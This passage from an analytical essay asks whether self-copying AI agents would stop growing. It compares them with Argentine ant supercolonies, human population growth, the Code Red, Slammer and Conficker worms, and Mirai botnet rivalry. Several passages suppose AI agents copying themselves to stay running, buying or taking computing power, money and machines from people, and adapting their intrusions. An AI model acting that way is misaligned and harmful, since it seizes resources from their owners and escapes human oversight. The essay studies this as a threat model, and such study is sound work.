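Biologists usually explain such cooperation by kinship. A worker that raises sisters instead of laying eggs passes on many of its genes through them. Natural selection favours helping when the number of extra offspring the relative gains, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the number the helper loses.

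Supercolonies seem to break this rule. Two ants from the same nest are on average no more closely related than any two from the same supercolony, so by the usual measure their relatedness is zero. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the right measure depends on who competes with whom. If supercolonies compete for territory, an ant's relatedness to its own supercolony should be measured relative to neighboring supercolonies. In two of the native populations, about a quarter of the genetic variation lay between supercolonies, so by this measure members of the same supercolony are relatives.

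Competition between supercolonies can also remove cheats. A mutation that made larvae grow into queens instead of workers would spread within its own supercolony, which would then run short of workers and lose ground to a neighbour. Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range*, found that about a third of native supercolonies were replaced by others each year, and they argue that this turnover helps preserve cooperation. The giant supercolonies abroad have few neighbours to replace them, so Pedersen and colleagues expect selfish mutations to spread more easily there and make these supercolonies unstable in the long run. If so, the peace inside them results from past fighting between small supercolonies in South America.

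Copies of an AI agent could be far more alike than these ants, whose genes vary considerably even within the main European supercolony. But the ants avoid fighting each other because of inherited cues and a long history of selection, and a software agent would need some other reason, such as its training or instructions. Two identical agents might share a server if they work towards a common goal, but compete for it if each aims to keep itself running.

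## Humans as a species that raised its own limits

Like Argentine ants, humans cooperate in very large numbers. Unlike the ants, they also plan years ahead and rebuild the systems that supply them.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) puts the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC. By October 2026 it was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). An ecologist who had watched humans hunt and gather for 100,000 years might reasonably have estimated their carrying capacity at a few million, which would have been too low by a factor of about 2,000.

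### Farming, trade and fertiliser

Carrying capacity, the population size at which shortage stops growth, depends on how a population gets its food. Wild land feeds few people because most of what grows there is inedible to them or eaten by other animals. Farmers replace the wild plants with crops and keep other animals off. By Kremer's figures, the world population rose from 4 million to 170 million between 10,000 BC and the year 1, while farming spread.

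Trade lets people live where the land could not feed them, and brings in what is scarce locally, such as usable nitrogen. Every harvest removes nitrogen from the soil, and most plants cannot use the nitrogen gas in the air. In the nineteenth century, ships carried usable nitrogen across oceans as Peruvian guano (seabird droppings) and Chilean saltpetre, but these deposits were limited.

In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia from nitrogen gas and hydrogen, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that the number of people supported by a hectare of arable land rose from 1.9 in 1908 to 4.3 in 2008, mainly because of nitrogen fertilizer made with this process. It also estimates that this fertilizer fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008.

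Erisman et al. estimated those shares by comparing the actual population with the number of people that farms could have fed without synthetic nitrogen. They assumed that other improvements would still have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. If better seeds and machinery would have raised it by more, the true shares are lower. But an earlier estimate by Vaclav Smil was about 40%, and Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* finds that published estimates roughly agree. The estimates are also based on people's actual diets. People in rich countries eat a lot of meat, which needs more nitrogen than plant food does, so farms could have fed some of the same people with less fertiliser if diets had included less meat.

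Haber said in his Nobel lecture that the growing demand for food had been his main motive (he also wanted to supply Germany with explosives). A food shortage reduces a rabbit population, but the prospect of one led Haber to look for a way to avoid it.

### What people take from other species

Whether human growth stopped at a harmless level depends on which species are considered. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) uses hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every major group of living things, counting only carbon so that differences in water content don't matter. Humans contain about 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 and wild mammals 0.007. People and their livestock therefore make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals.

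The wild-mammal figure is the least certain of the three. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defend their later estimate against a rival method that put just 158 species at 55 million tonnes. They object that the method gives implausibly large populations and that ten species account for about 85% of its total. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with humans. If wild mammals weighed three times as much as Bar-On and colleagues estimated, people and livestock would still make up 88% of total mammal biomass.

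Bar-On and colleagues also estimate that the mass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold since before the extinctions of large animals that humans helped cause, which began some 50,000 years ago. They warn that the earlier mass is very hard to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that this uncertainty has gone largely unnoticed and that past herbivores may have been more abundant, which would make the decline even larger.

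Mammals are a tiny part of life on Earth, and humans account for only about 0.01% of all living carbon. A broader measure is the share of plant growth that people take, which ecologists call the human appropriation of net primary production. As Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production*, explain, it compares what remains for other species after harvest with what natural vegetation would have produced:

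appropriation = (potential growth − actual growth) + harvest

Suppose a forest would grow 10 tonnes of plant matter a year, and the field that replaced it grows 8, of which people harvest 5. People have appropriated the 2 tonnes of lost growth plus the 5 tonnes harvested, or 70% of what the forest would have grown. If fertiliser then raises the field's growth to 10 tonnes and the harvest to 6, people get more food but appropriate only 60%. This is one reason the human population could grow faster than its share of the world's plant growth.

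Estimates of the global share of plant growth that humans take vary with what researchers count. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites about a third of plant growth on land, and 60–100% in some regions, while *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* cites 40% worldwide. By any of these estimates, humans have taken a large part of what all land animals live on. The middle version of the claim, that growth stops at a harmless level, therefore fails here if harm to most other large mammals counts.

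### Growth that sped up with numbers

In the logistic equation, growth per individual falls as a population becomes more crowded. Over most of history, however, growth per person rose as the human population grew. Kremer explains this with two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, who argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population rises until the food supply limits it. If people multiply quickly enough, their number N stays close to the carrying capacity K, and the two grow at the same rate.

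The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something useful. A plough design is not used up when a neighbour copies it, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. K then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

(1/K) dK/dt = hN

Here h combines how inventive people are with how many extra people each improvement can feed. Since N stays close to K, the population follows

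dN/dt = hN²

The growth rate per individual is now hN, which rises with the population. The solution is

N = 1 / (h(T − t))

where t is the date and T is a fixed date at which N becomes infinite. Every doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The historical estimates come surprisingly close to this. If we interpolate between the entries in Kremer's table, the population of 170 million in the year 1 had doubled by about 1150. The next four doublings took roughly 580, 145, 75 and 37 years.

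In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had fitted nearly the same equation to 24 population estimates. They found that T fell in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and titled their paper *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The population biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was von Foerster's birthday and a joke. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the growth more by cooperation than by invention, since people who can communicate form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature.

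Kremer tested the idea in two ways. He first used population estimates spanning a million years, and found that the annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. The early estimates are partly guesswork, but random errors in them would tend to hide such a pattern.

The other test was a natural experiment that began around 10,000 BC, when the ice sheets melted and rising seas cut several populations off from each other. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have developed better technology and supported denser populations. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania was about as densely populated as Australia, even though its land was mostly better, and it lacked many of the mainland's tools. The people of tiny Flinders Island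 had died out about 4,000 years after the sea rose.

Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also predicted less than a sixth of the density that the Americas reached. Still, Flinders Island shows that the ability to plan did not guarantee growth. Kremer notes that the Tasmanians even lost skills, such as making bone tools.

### Why the acceleration ended

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the 1960 equation's totals stayed fairly accurate until around 1993, after which the gap between them and the actual population widened. Kremer's relationship would imply growth of more than 4% a year for a population of 8.3 billion, but the average since 1990 has been about 1.2%.

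Kremer's explanation is that people can have children only so fast. Once technology improved faster than the population could grow, the population (N) fell behind the carrying capacity (K) and the average person became richer. More money had meant more surviving children when incomes were low, but as incomes rose, parents' time became more valuable, women in particular could earn more, and education spread, so people had fewer children.

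Fertility has fallen so far that two-thirds of people now live in countries below the replacement level of about 2.1 births per woman, the rate a population needs to replace itself, according to Nater (2026), in *Experts*. An analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) finds that humanity as a whole has probably fallen below it too. The world's population can still grow for decades, because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

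Human population growth slowed mainly because people wanted smaller families, not because resources ran short. If shortage were the main cause, birth rates should have fallen first and furthest among the poor. Instead they fell as incomes rose, and Japan's population is shrinking although the country has enough food and shelter. Resources still have some effect, because housing and childcare are expensive and some couples would have more children if they were cheaper.

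The trend towards smaller families may not last. Groups that prefer large families, and pass the preference on to their children, will become a larger share of the population, much as resistant rabbits did in Australia. Nobody knows whether this will outweigh the pressures behind the trend.

### Are the limits only delayed?

Malthus described the world before 1798 fairly well. Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared societies up to the year 1500 and found that better land and technology had no significant effect on income per person, as we would expect if extra food mostly led to more people. Enemies and disasters also reduced populations. China's population fell from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, after the Mongol conquests, and the Black Death then killed about a third of Europe's population. World population had still passed its earlier peak by 1500.

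Malthus's successors have a poor record as forecasters. Eberstadt recalls in *Doom and Demography* that Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and 1980s. But a wrong date does not prove that there is no limit. The more careful modern argument is that people have raised carrying capacity partly by using up resources they cannot replace.

Energy is the clearest example. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* estimates that hunter-gatherers used about a tenth of a calorie to obtain each calorie of food. By around 1900 people used one calorie, and they now use ten or more, mostly from fossil fuels. Those fuels also power ammonia factories and warm the climate. The same article projected that demand for fresh water would exceed the sustainable supply around 2040.

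Farming also damages the soils and ecosystems it depends on. In 2005, farms used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from Haber's process, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes in food. Some of the rest acidifies soils and feeds algae in coastal waters. According to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, the loss of wildlife has in many places made ecosystems less able to sustain food production.

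So K can fall again, and a population that grew to match a temporary K may then exceed it. Substitutes such as solar power and less wasteful fertiliser use could prevent that, but past success doesn't guarantee that people will adopt them in time. Even if the pessimists are right, the limit has been delayed long enough for the population to grow ninefold since 1800, and a limit that takes effect centuries later does little to protect whatever the growth harms in the meantime.

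### Planning agents and planning defenders

Humans show that a replicator able to plan does not necessarily face a fixed limit. An AI agent that pays for the computing it uses might not even have to invent anything to raise its limit, because companies that sell computing would have a reason to build more, as they would for any other customer.

But the limit on human numbers rose over millennia, and the population could never grow much faster than a few percent a year. A population of software agents can double in days, while a data centre or a chip factory takes much longer to build. The agents could therefore fill all the machines they can afford long before they had any effect on the supply of machines, and at that point their situation would be closer to that of bacteria in a dish than to that of humanity.

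Invention might shorten the wait. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth broke the loop in which more people produced more technology, and that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers. A copied researcher does not need twenty years to grow up. But Kremer's equation assumes that each additional person adds new ideas, and identical copies may often have the same ones. The loop also requires the agents to do research, and an agent that only sells services and copies itself would not do any.

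Agents also might not share the preference that slowed human population growth. Richer people chose to have fewer children, but an agent with more money could buy more copies of itself. If some agents copied themselves more readily than others, they would come to outnumber the rest.

Humanity is only one case, and it differs most from self-copying agents in the opposition it faced. The mammoths and wild cattle that humans displaced could not organise to keep their land. Self-copying agents would be trying to take over machines, electricity and money that already belong to people, who can also plan, notice a rising bill or a missing server, and change the rules about who may buy computing power.

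## How the worms Code Red, Slammer and Conficker stopped growing

Computer worms are the closest well-measured precedent for self-copying AI agents. They are software that runs on machines whose owners can respond, and researchers have sometimes counted their copies minute by minute. Code Red, Slammer and Conficker each spread around the world in the 2000s, although none could plan or learn.

### Computer infections as epidemics

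In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the mathematics of infectious disease to computer viruses. Unlike worms, viruses need a person to pass on a disk or open a file. In the standard model, each machine is either healthy or infected. Infected machines infect others at one rate and owners clean them at another. The virus spreads only if the first rate is higher, which means its reproduction number is above one.

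Most real viruses spread poorly. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) analysed incidents in a large group of PCs and found that only a small fraction of known viruses had ever appeared there, partly because many were too weak to meet the condition. The others spread more slowly than exponentially, which the paper attributes to people exchanging software within small circles. But the condition includes the rate at which people clean their machines, so human defenders were partly responsible for these failures.

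To model a worm, suppose that some machines on the internet share a flaw that lets it in, and let a be the share of them that it has already infected. Each copy tries addresses at random. At the start, when nearly all the vulnerable machines are still healthy, a copy infects β new ones per unit of time, and β is called the contact rate. Later, a share a of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only β(1 − a). Multiplying by the share of machines that are searching gives

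da/dt = βa(1 − a)

This is the logistic equation with a in place of N/K, so the infection follows the same S-shaped curve. New infections come fastest when half the machines are infected. After that, there are more copies searching but fewer machines left to find, so growth slows. The equation leaves out losses, which is reasonable for an outbreak that lasts minutes or hours.

The contact rate depends on the number of targets. If each copy tries s addresses a second out of A possible addresses, and V of those belong to vulnerable machines, then

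β = sV/A

Halving the number of vulnerable machines halves the maximum number a worm can infect and makes the number of infected machines take twice as long to double. Patches that owners install before an outbreak therefore both limit how far the worm can spread and slow it down.

### Code Red's programmed stop

Code Red infected machines running Microsoft's web-server software. The first version appeared in July 2001 and spread slowly, because every copy worked through the same list of addresses, so it mostly tried machines that other copies had already tried. On 19 July a new version began to spread. The only difference was that each copy had its own random list.

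In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked the Code Red worm by monitoring a block of about one in 256 of all internet addresses and recording which machines tried to contact addresses there that had no computer. They counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak.

Code Red's growth was already slowing by the evening, but its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight and attack the White House website instead. It would otherwise have infected more machines, so the end of the first outbreak is not evidence for any ecological limit.

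Code Red's second outbreak is better evidence that a shortage of hosts can slow a worm. The worm began to spread again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 machines by midnight. New infections declined that evening because copies had trouble finding vulnerable machines that were still uninfected. The total was probably lower than in July because some owners had installed Microsoft's patch.

Recovering from Code Red and a later worm that used the same flaw cost an estimated $2.6 billion. The damage could have been greater, but the attack on the White House site was easy to block because the worm targeted a fixed numerical address, and the worm did little harm to the machines it infected. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) attribute the internet's stability more to luck than to diligence.

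### Slammer runs short of bandwidth

On 25 January 2003, Slammer attacked machines running Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they regard as a minimum. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute, while Code Red took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

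Code Red and Slammer differed mainly in how fast each copy could search. A copy of Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies and tried about 11 addresses a second. Slammer did not wait, so an average copy tried about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak. With 4.3 billion possible addresses and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula for β gives Slammer a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The measured time was 8.5 seconds, which the formula would give if about 88,000 machines were vulnerable.

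If 75,000 copies of Slammer had each kept trying 4,000 addresses a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The measured total levelled off at about 55 million after three minutes, because the copies were competing for the same internet connections and some networks had failed under the load. This is a true resource limit, since each new copy left less bandwidth for the others.

The shortage of bandwidth hardly changed the outcome. If Slammer had followed the simple equation from a single infected machine, it would have reached 90% of its targets in a little under three minutes, so the shortage delayed it by about seven minutes at most. Many network operators began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

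The shortage also caused most of the damage, because people needed the same network capacity. Slammer contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes most of the disruption to infected machines flooding their own networks with traffic. Some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, as did data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights.

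### A ceiling set by one flaw

Each of these worms could infect only machines that had one particular flaw and no patch. Slammer infected 75,000 machines, a tiny part of the internet, and could not infect the rest however many copies it made. Most computers did not run the vulnerable software, and some owners had installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. Rivals and natural enemies did not contribute to this limit.

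The worm also could not increase the number of machines it could infect, because it had only one way of getting into a machine. An AI agent that can adapt its approach to each target, as some have done in laboratory networks, would not be limited to the same fixed set of machines.

Slammer is a good test of the middle version of the claim, that growth stops at a harmless level. The number of infected machines levelled off at a low figure, but by then the worm had disrupted banks and emergency services. *Inside the Slammer Worm* also points out that a similar worm could have stopped searching after ten minutes and stayed hidden on the infected machines to do harm later. Growth would have ended just as early, but defenders might never have identified many of the infected machines.

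### Conficker's long tail

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Its author built it to control infected machines remotely, and it spread in several ways, including on USB sticks. A year later it was on five to thirteen million computers, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the defence written for the US government. One security firm put the peak at 15 million, which others thought too high.

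The range is wide because researchers count internet addresses, and many providers regularly give the same machine a new address. In August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses sending out Code Red over two weeks, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

Companies, researchers and the organisations that run internet domains formed a group to fight Conficker. Each day, infected machines tried to contact 250 domains chosen by a formula, and the worm's author needed to control only one of them to send new instructions. Defenders worked out the formula and registered or blocked the domains first. The author then released a version that chose from 50,000 domains a day, across more than 100 national and other registries, and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The group had less than three weeks to organise a response across more than 100 countries.

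The group working to block Conficker's instructions mostly succeeded, although the worm's author managed to update nearly a million machines, and someone used them to sell fake antivirus software. But blocking the instructions did not remove the copies. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the measures contained the worm but did not eradicate it. The group considered not cleaning up infected computers its biggest failure.

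Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured the cleanup of Conficker. Defenders had kept the domains they took over and logged every infected machine that tried to contact those domains, so the researchers could follow the worm in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. They counted IP addresses hourly to reduce double counting of machines whose addresses changed. In a typical country, the number of infections followed an S-shaped curve to a peak around the end of 2010, then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week.

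Asghari and colleagues conclude that Conficker probably peaked because it had run out of vulnerable machines, though businesses may also have stopped it from reinfecting their networks. The peak did not coincide with a new patch or any arrests. Infections then fell by a median of 37% a year, with declines ranging from about 23% in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines still had the worm. Dark Reading's *Conficker* reports that the security company Trend Micro was still blocking it about 300,000 times a year between 2015 and 2017.

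A decline of 37% a year is about 0.9% a week. At that rate a copy lasts about two years on average, so each copy would need to infect only one new machine every two years to keep the worm's numbers steady. Machines were actually cleaned somewhat faster than this, because any new infections partly offset the cleaning in the measured decline. Still, a replicator that people remove this slowly can sustain itself even if it spreads very slowly.

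Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers find and clean customers' infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centres sped up the worm's decline. Only seven countries had one, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because its author had lost control of it. In many countries the worm declined more slowly than the vulnerable versions of Windows did, which suggests that people with infected machines replaced or upgraded them later than average.

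The height of the peak varied much more, from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1% in others. Countries with high rates of software piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, even after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software.

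### Patching as an immune response

Installing a patch is like acquiring immunity, and removing a worm is like recovering from an illness, but a machine can recover without becoming immune. Restarting a machine removed Code Red from its memory but left the flaw that had let the worm in. On 19 July, so many copies were searching for vulnerable machines that many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

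An animal's immune system responds without anyone deciding that it should, but people did every part of the work against these worms. Researchers found the flaws, Microsoft's engineers wrote the patches and owners installed them. In all three cases the patch existed before the outbreak, by about three weeks for Code Red, a month for Conficker and six months for Slammer, so the delay was in getting people to install it.

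After the first Code Red outbreak, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the previously infected addresses every day. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day. The patched share doubled from 32% to 64% only after the worm had started to spread again. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of these machines in Britain and 13% in China.

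Companies have to update antivirus software for each new worm, so it is a poor example of the already-present enemy that the strong version requires. Conficker also switched off several common antivirus programs. Automatic updates are more like an immune system, because a company can protect millions of machines without waiting for each owner to act, but they are still a deliberate defence.

### Weak infections on uneven networks

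Some computer viruses persisted for months at very low levels, which the simple model has trouble explaining. If people clean infected machines at rate δ and the machines can then catch the virus again, the equation becomes

da/dt = βa(1 − a) − δa

and the infected share settles at 1 − δ/β. For a virus to settle at 1% of machines, β would have to be only about 1% larger than δ. It would be a strange coincidence if many different viruses were so finely balanced.

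In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani offered another explanation in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many disappeared within two months, but the survivors typically lasted another 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. Viruses spread along contacts between people, and some people have far more contacts than others.

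Suppose machine i has kᵢ links to other machines, and an infection crosses each link at a rate λ, measured relative to the rate of cleaning. If we follow a link at random, we are more likely to arrive at a machine with many links. The average number of links at machines reached in this way is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the mean of the squares divided by the mean. The infection can persist if

λ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

If every machine has six links, this threshold is 6/36, or about 0.17. In a "scale-free" network, a few hubs have very many links, and the mean of the squared link counts keeps rising as the network grows. The threshold then falls towards zero, so even a very weak infection can persist by repeatedly reinfecting the hubs. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proved in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* that this holds whether or not hubs tend to link to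 other hubs.

An infection can persist while remaining rare. In the 2001 paper's model network, where machines have six links on average, an infection with λ = 0.05 would settle at a level where about one machine in 400 is infected.

Real networks are finite, so their largest hub has a limited number of links and the threshold is never exactly zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani limit their zero-threshold result to "sufficiently large networks". In their largest simulated network, with 8.5 million machines, the biggest hub would have roughly 9,000 links and the formula would give a threshold of about 0.04. That is a quarter of the value for a uniform network with the same average number of links, so the uneven distribution of links still lowers the threshold considerably. In a finite network, every infection also eventually dies out by chance, though this takes longer in larger networks.

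A more serious problem is the model's assumption that a cleaned machine can immediately catch the same virus again. Alun Lloyd, who studied the same question with Robert May, raised this objection in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*. If owners patch their machines when they clean them, the hubs soon become immune and the virus can no longer spread through them. The model also assumes that people clean hubs no faster than other machines, although a company would normally protect its busiest servers first.

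The result does not apply to Code Red or Slammer, because they could try any address from any machine without needing existing contacts. It is more relevant to a replicator that spreads through messages or shared accounts. Such a replicator could persist even if it spread poorly.

### Welchia, a worm written to remove a worm

If people are slow to clean their machines, another replicator might clean them instead. The idea of a useful worm goes back at least to 1982, when John Shoch and Jon Hupp at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto wrote five worms for harmless tasks such as posting announcements. According to Moore and colleagues, researchers gave up on such tools after realising how serious a malfunction could be.

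In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading through Windows computers, someone released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia used the same flaw as Blaster. Bekker (2003) reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* that Welchia tried to delete Blaster and download Microsoft's patch. Each machine it patched would have left one fewer for either worm to infect.

But Welchia had to search for machines, which flooded networks with traffic. Rowe (2003) wrote in *Re*, a message to a mailing list for university security staff, that the worm "effectively stopped all traffic" on the network at Oakland University in Michigan, though the after-effects of a power cut contributed. The security company Symantec received reports of severe disruption inside large companies, and one of its managers said Welchia was preventing staff from cleaning up after Blaster, according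 to ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003).

These reports date from Welchia's first days, and one is from a company that sells security software. They don't include a count of the machines Welchia patched, so it may have shortened the Blaster outbreak even while it disrupted networks. Welchia is also a single, badly designed test of counter-replicators, and a worm that searched more slowly would have caused less trouble. Welchia multiplied on the computers it was supposed to protect, while myxoma virus had the advantage of multiplying inside the rabbits that farmers wanted dead.

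## Mirai and rival malware competing for the same devices

Since 2016, dozens of rival programs have competed for the same home routers, security cameras and video recorders, and researchers have counted many of the devices they held. The strong version of the claim depends on whether this competition reduces the total number of infected devices, which would give owners some protection, or only changes which program holds each device, which would not help them.

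### Mirai's rise and fall

Mirai was malware that built botnets, networks of infected devices that take orders from one operator. Its operators mainly used them to knock websites and game servers offline by flooding them with traffic. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked Mirai for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses, the method researchers had used for Code Red. They counted the devices that were searching for new targets at the start of each hour.

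Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016 and infected 834 devices within a minute and 64,500 within 20 hours. At first the number of infected devices doubled every 75 minutes, half as fast as Code Red, perhaps because cameras and routers have little computing power and slow connections. The number levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

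Mirai shut down rival malware on each device it infected and closed the route it had used to enter, so that other malware couldn't use it. But, as with Code Red, a restart removed Mirai and left the device vulnerable, so Mirai and its rivals could compete for the device again after every restart.

Rivals probably did not cause most of Mirai's fall to 100,000 devices. Between September and February, Mirai lost 98.5% of its devices on Telefónica Colombia's network and 90% on that of VNPT, a Vietnamese company. Antonakakis and colleagues take these losses to suggest that some network operators had acted against it. Their count covers only Mirai and its variants, so other malware may have taken some of the missing devices. But Hajime, a competitor, had infected only tens of thousands of devices by April 2017 (Goldman, 2017, *Hajime Malware Infects Tens of Thousands of IoT Devices*), too few to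 explain a loss of more than 200,000.

### Many operators with the same code

On 30 September 2016 Mirai's source code appeared on a hackers' forum, and other people began to release their own variants. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, though one person may have run several. The original botnet was the largest until mid-October, when two newer ones overtook it. Some operators also attacked each other. Of the 484 control-server addresses in the study, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

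The total number of infected devices roughly doubled in late November, even as the variants multiplied. This happened after one variant began to infect a type of home router that earlier versions could not. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had such routers, soon sent out an automatic update, and most of the new infections in Europe had gone by 10 December. Rivalry may have helped raise the total, because an operator who cannot easily take devices from others has a reason to look for new kinds to infect.

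In early 2018, Harm Griffioen and Christian Doerr measured the rivalry directly. They ran 7,500 decoy devices for six weeks and recorded 300 million login attempts, many of which revealed the variant responsible. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, reports 39 variants on a total of 203,920 machines over the six weeks, though fewer were infected at any one time. On average, 27,182 devices became infected each day and 26,757 lost their infection. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on devices that had been infected before. Griffioen calls the competition "largely a zero-sum game".

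Most devices nevertheless had only one variant during the study, about 175,000 compared with 28,000 that switched at least once. After a restart, a device took 33 hours on average to become infected again, but only an hour and a half when the same variant returned. Operators' servers received the details of each infected device, so the operators could easily reinfect it. Variants also did not always evict their rivals, and 8.9% of infected devices carried more than one at once.

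The 39 variants coexisted, although the principle of competitive exclusion predicts that one would displace the rest. One reason may be that different variants suited different devices. On one network, infections with the MIORI variant lasted 106 minutes on average and those with MASUTA only 32 minutes, while Hajime infections lasted far longer than either. But MASUTA grew from 810 devices in Vietnam to 3,455 in a single day after its operator adapted it to infect an old video recorder. A specialised variant can infect devices that the others miss, which increases the total number infected.

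Griffioen puts the reproduction number at 1.0033 and concludes that the variants would have died out if their operators' servers had not kept reinfecting devices. The daily figures varied too much for a value this close to one to show whether the variants could have survived on their own. If the conclusion is right, people were sustaining these populations as well as fighting them.

### Two competitors and 300,000 devices

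A small example shows why competition can leave the total almost unchanged. Suppose that 300,000 devices are vulnerable and that strain B has them to itself. If all of them were free, each copy of B would infect 10 a day, and as free devices become scarce it infects proportionally fewer. An average copy lasts one day before a restart removes it. With F free devices, each copy of a strain adds

b × F/300,000 − μ

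copies a day, where b is the number it would infect if every device were free and μ is the loss rate. This is the worm equation with losses added. Growth stops when

F = 300,000 × μ/b

For B, with b = 10 and μ = 1, that leaves 30,000 devices free and 270,000 infected.

Strain A then arrives, searching twice as fast (b = 20). With 30,000 devices free, each copy of A infects two devices a day and is lost at a rate of one a day, so A spreads until only 15,000 are free. At that point each copy of B infects only half a device a day, which is less than its losses, and B dies out. A ends up with 285,000 devices, so competition has raised the total infected by 15,000. The strain that can survive on the fewest free devices wins, and it also leaves the fewest devices uninfected.

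| Situation | Strain left | Infected devices |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | B | 270,000 |
| A competes with B | A | 285,000 |
| The same, with losses five times as high for both | A | 225,000 |
| The same, with normal losses but half the devices secured | A | 135,000 |
| Defenders remove A, and B returns | B | 270,000 |

Raising the loss rate for both strains lowers the total number of infections, but the rate has to rise a lot to make a large difference. At five losses per copy per day, A still infects 225,000 devices. To eliminate A by restarts alone, owners would have to restart devices often enough that the average infection lasted less than 72 minutes. Securing devices permanently works better. A needs 15,000 free devices to sustain itself, however large the pool is, so if manufacturers secure half of the 300,000 devices, A can infect only 135,000.

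The example leaves out direct fights. Fighting would lower the total number of infections if it left devices empty, and in the laboratory, hostile Argentine ant colonies grew more slowly than peaceful ones. But ant colonies can't immediately replace workers that die fighting, whereas malware that evicts a rival is already running on the device, so the device stays infected.

### Hajime and BrickerBot

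Hajime infected many of the same kinds of devices as Mirai but did not use them for attacks. Like Mirai, it closed common routes into a device after entering. Some people suspected that its author was trying to protect the devices. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019) counted Hajime's copies from January to May 2018 using each copy's identifying digital key. This method is more reliable than counting IP addresses.

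Hajime held about 40,000 devices at a time until late March. Its operator then gave it a way to infect another make of router, and about a day later it held more than 93,000. It peaked at 95,746 in May, after a similar update. As with Mirai, the large increases came from being able to infect new kinds of device.

Before the March update, about 2,000 copies of Hajime disappeared every 20 minutes and about as many new ones appeared. Hajime therefore lost the equivalent of its whole population more than three times a day, yet its numbers stayed level. This suggests that frequent restarts are not enough to eliminate malware that can quickly reinfect devices.

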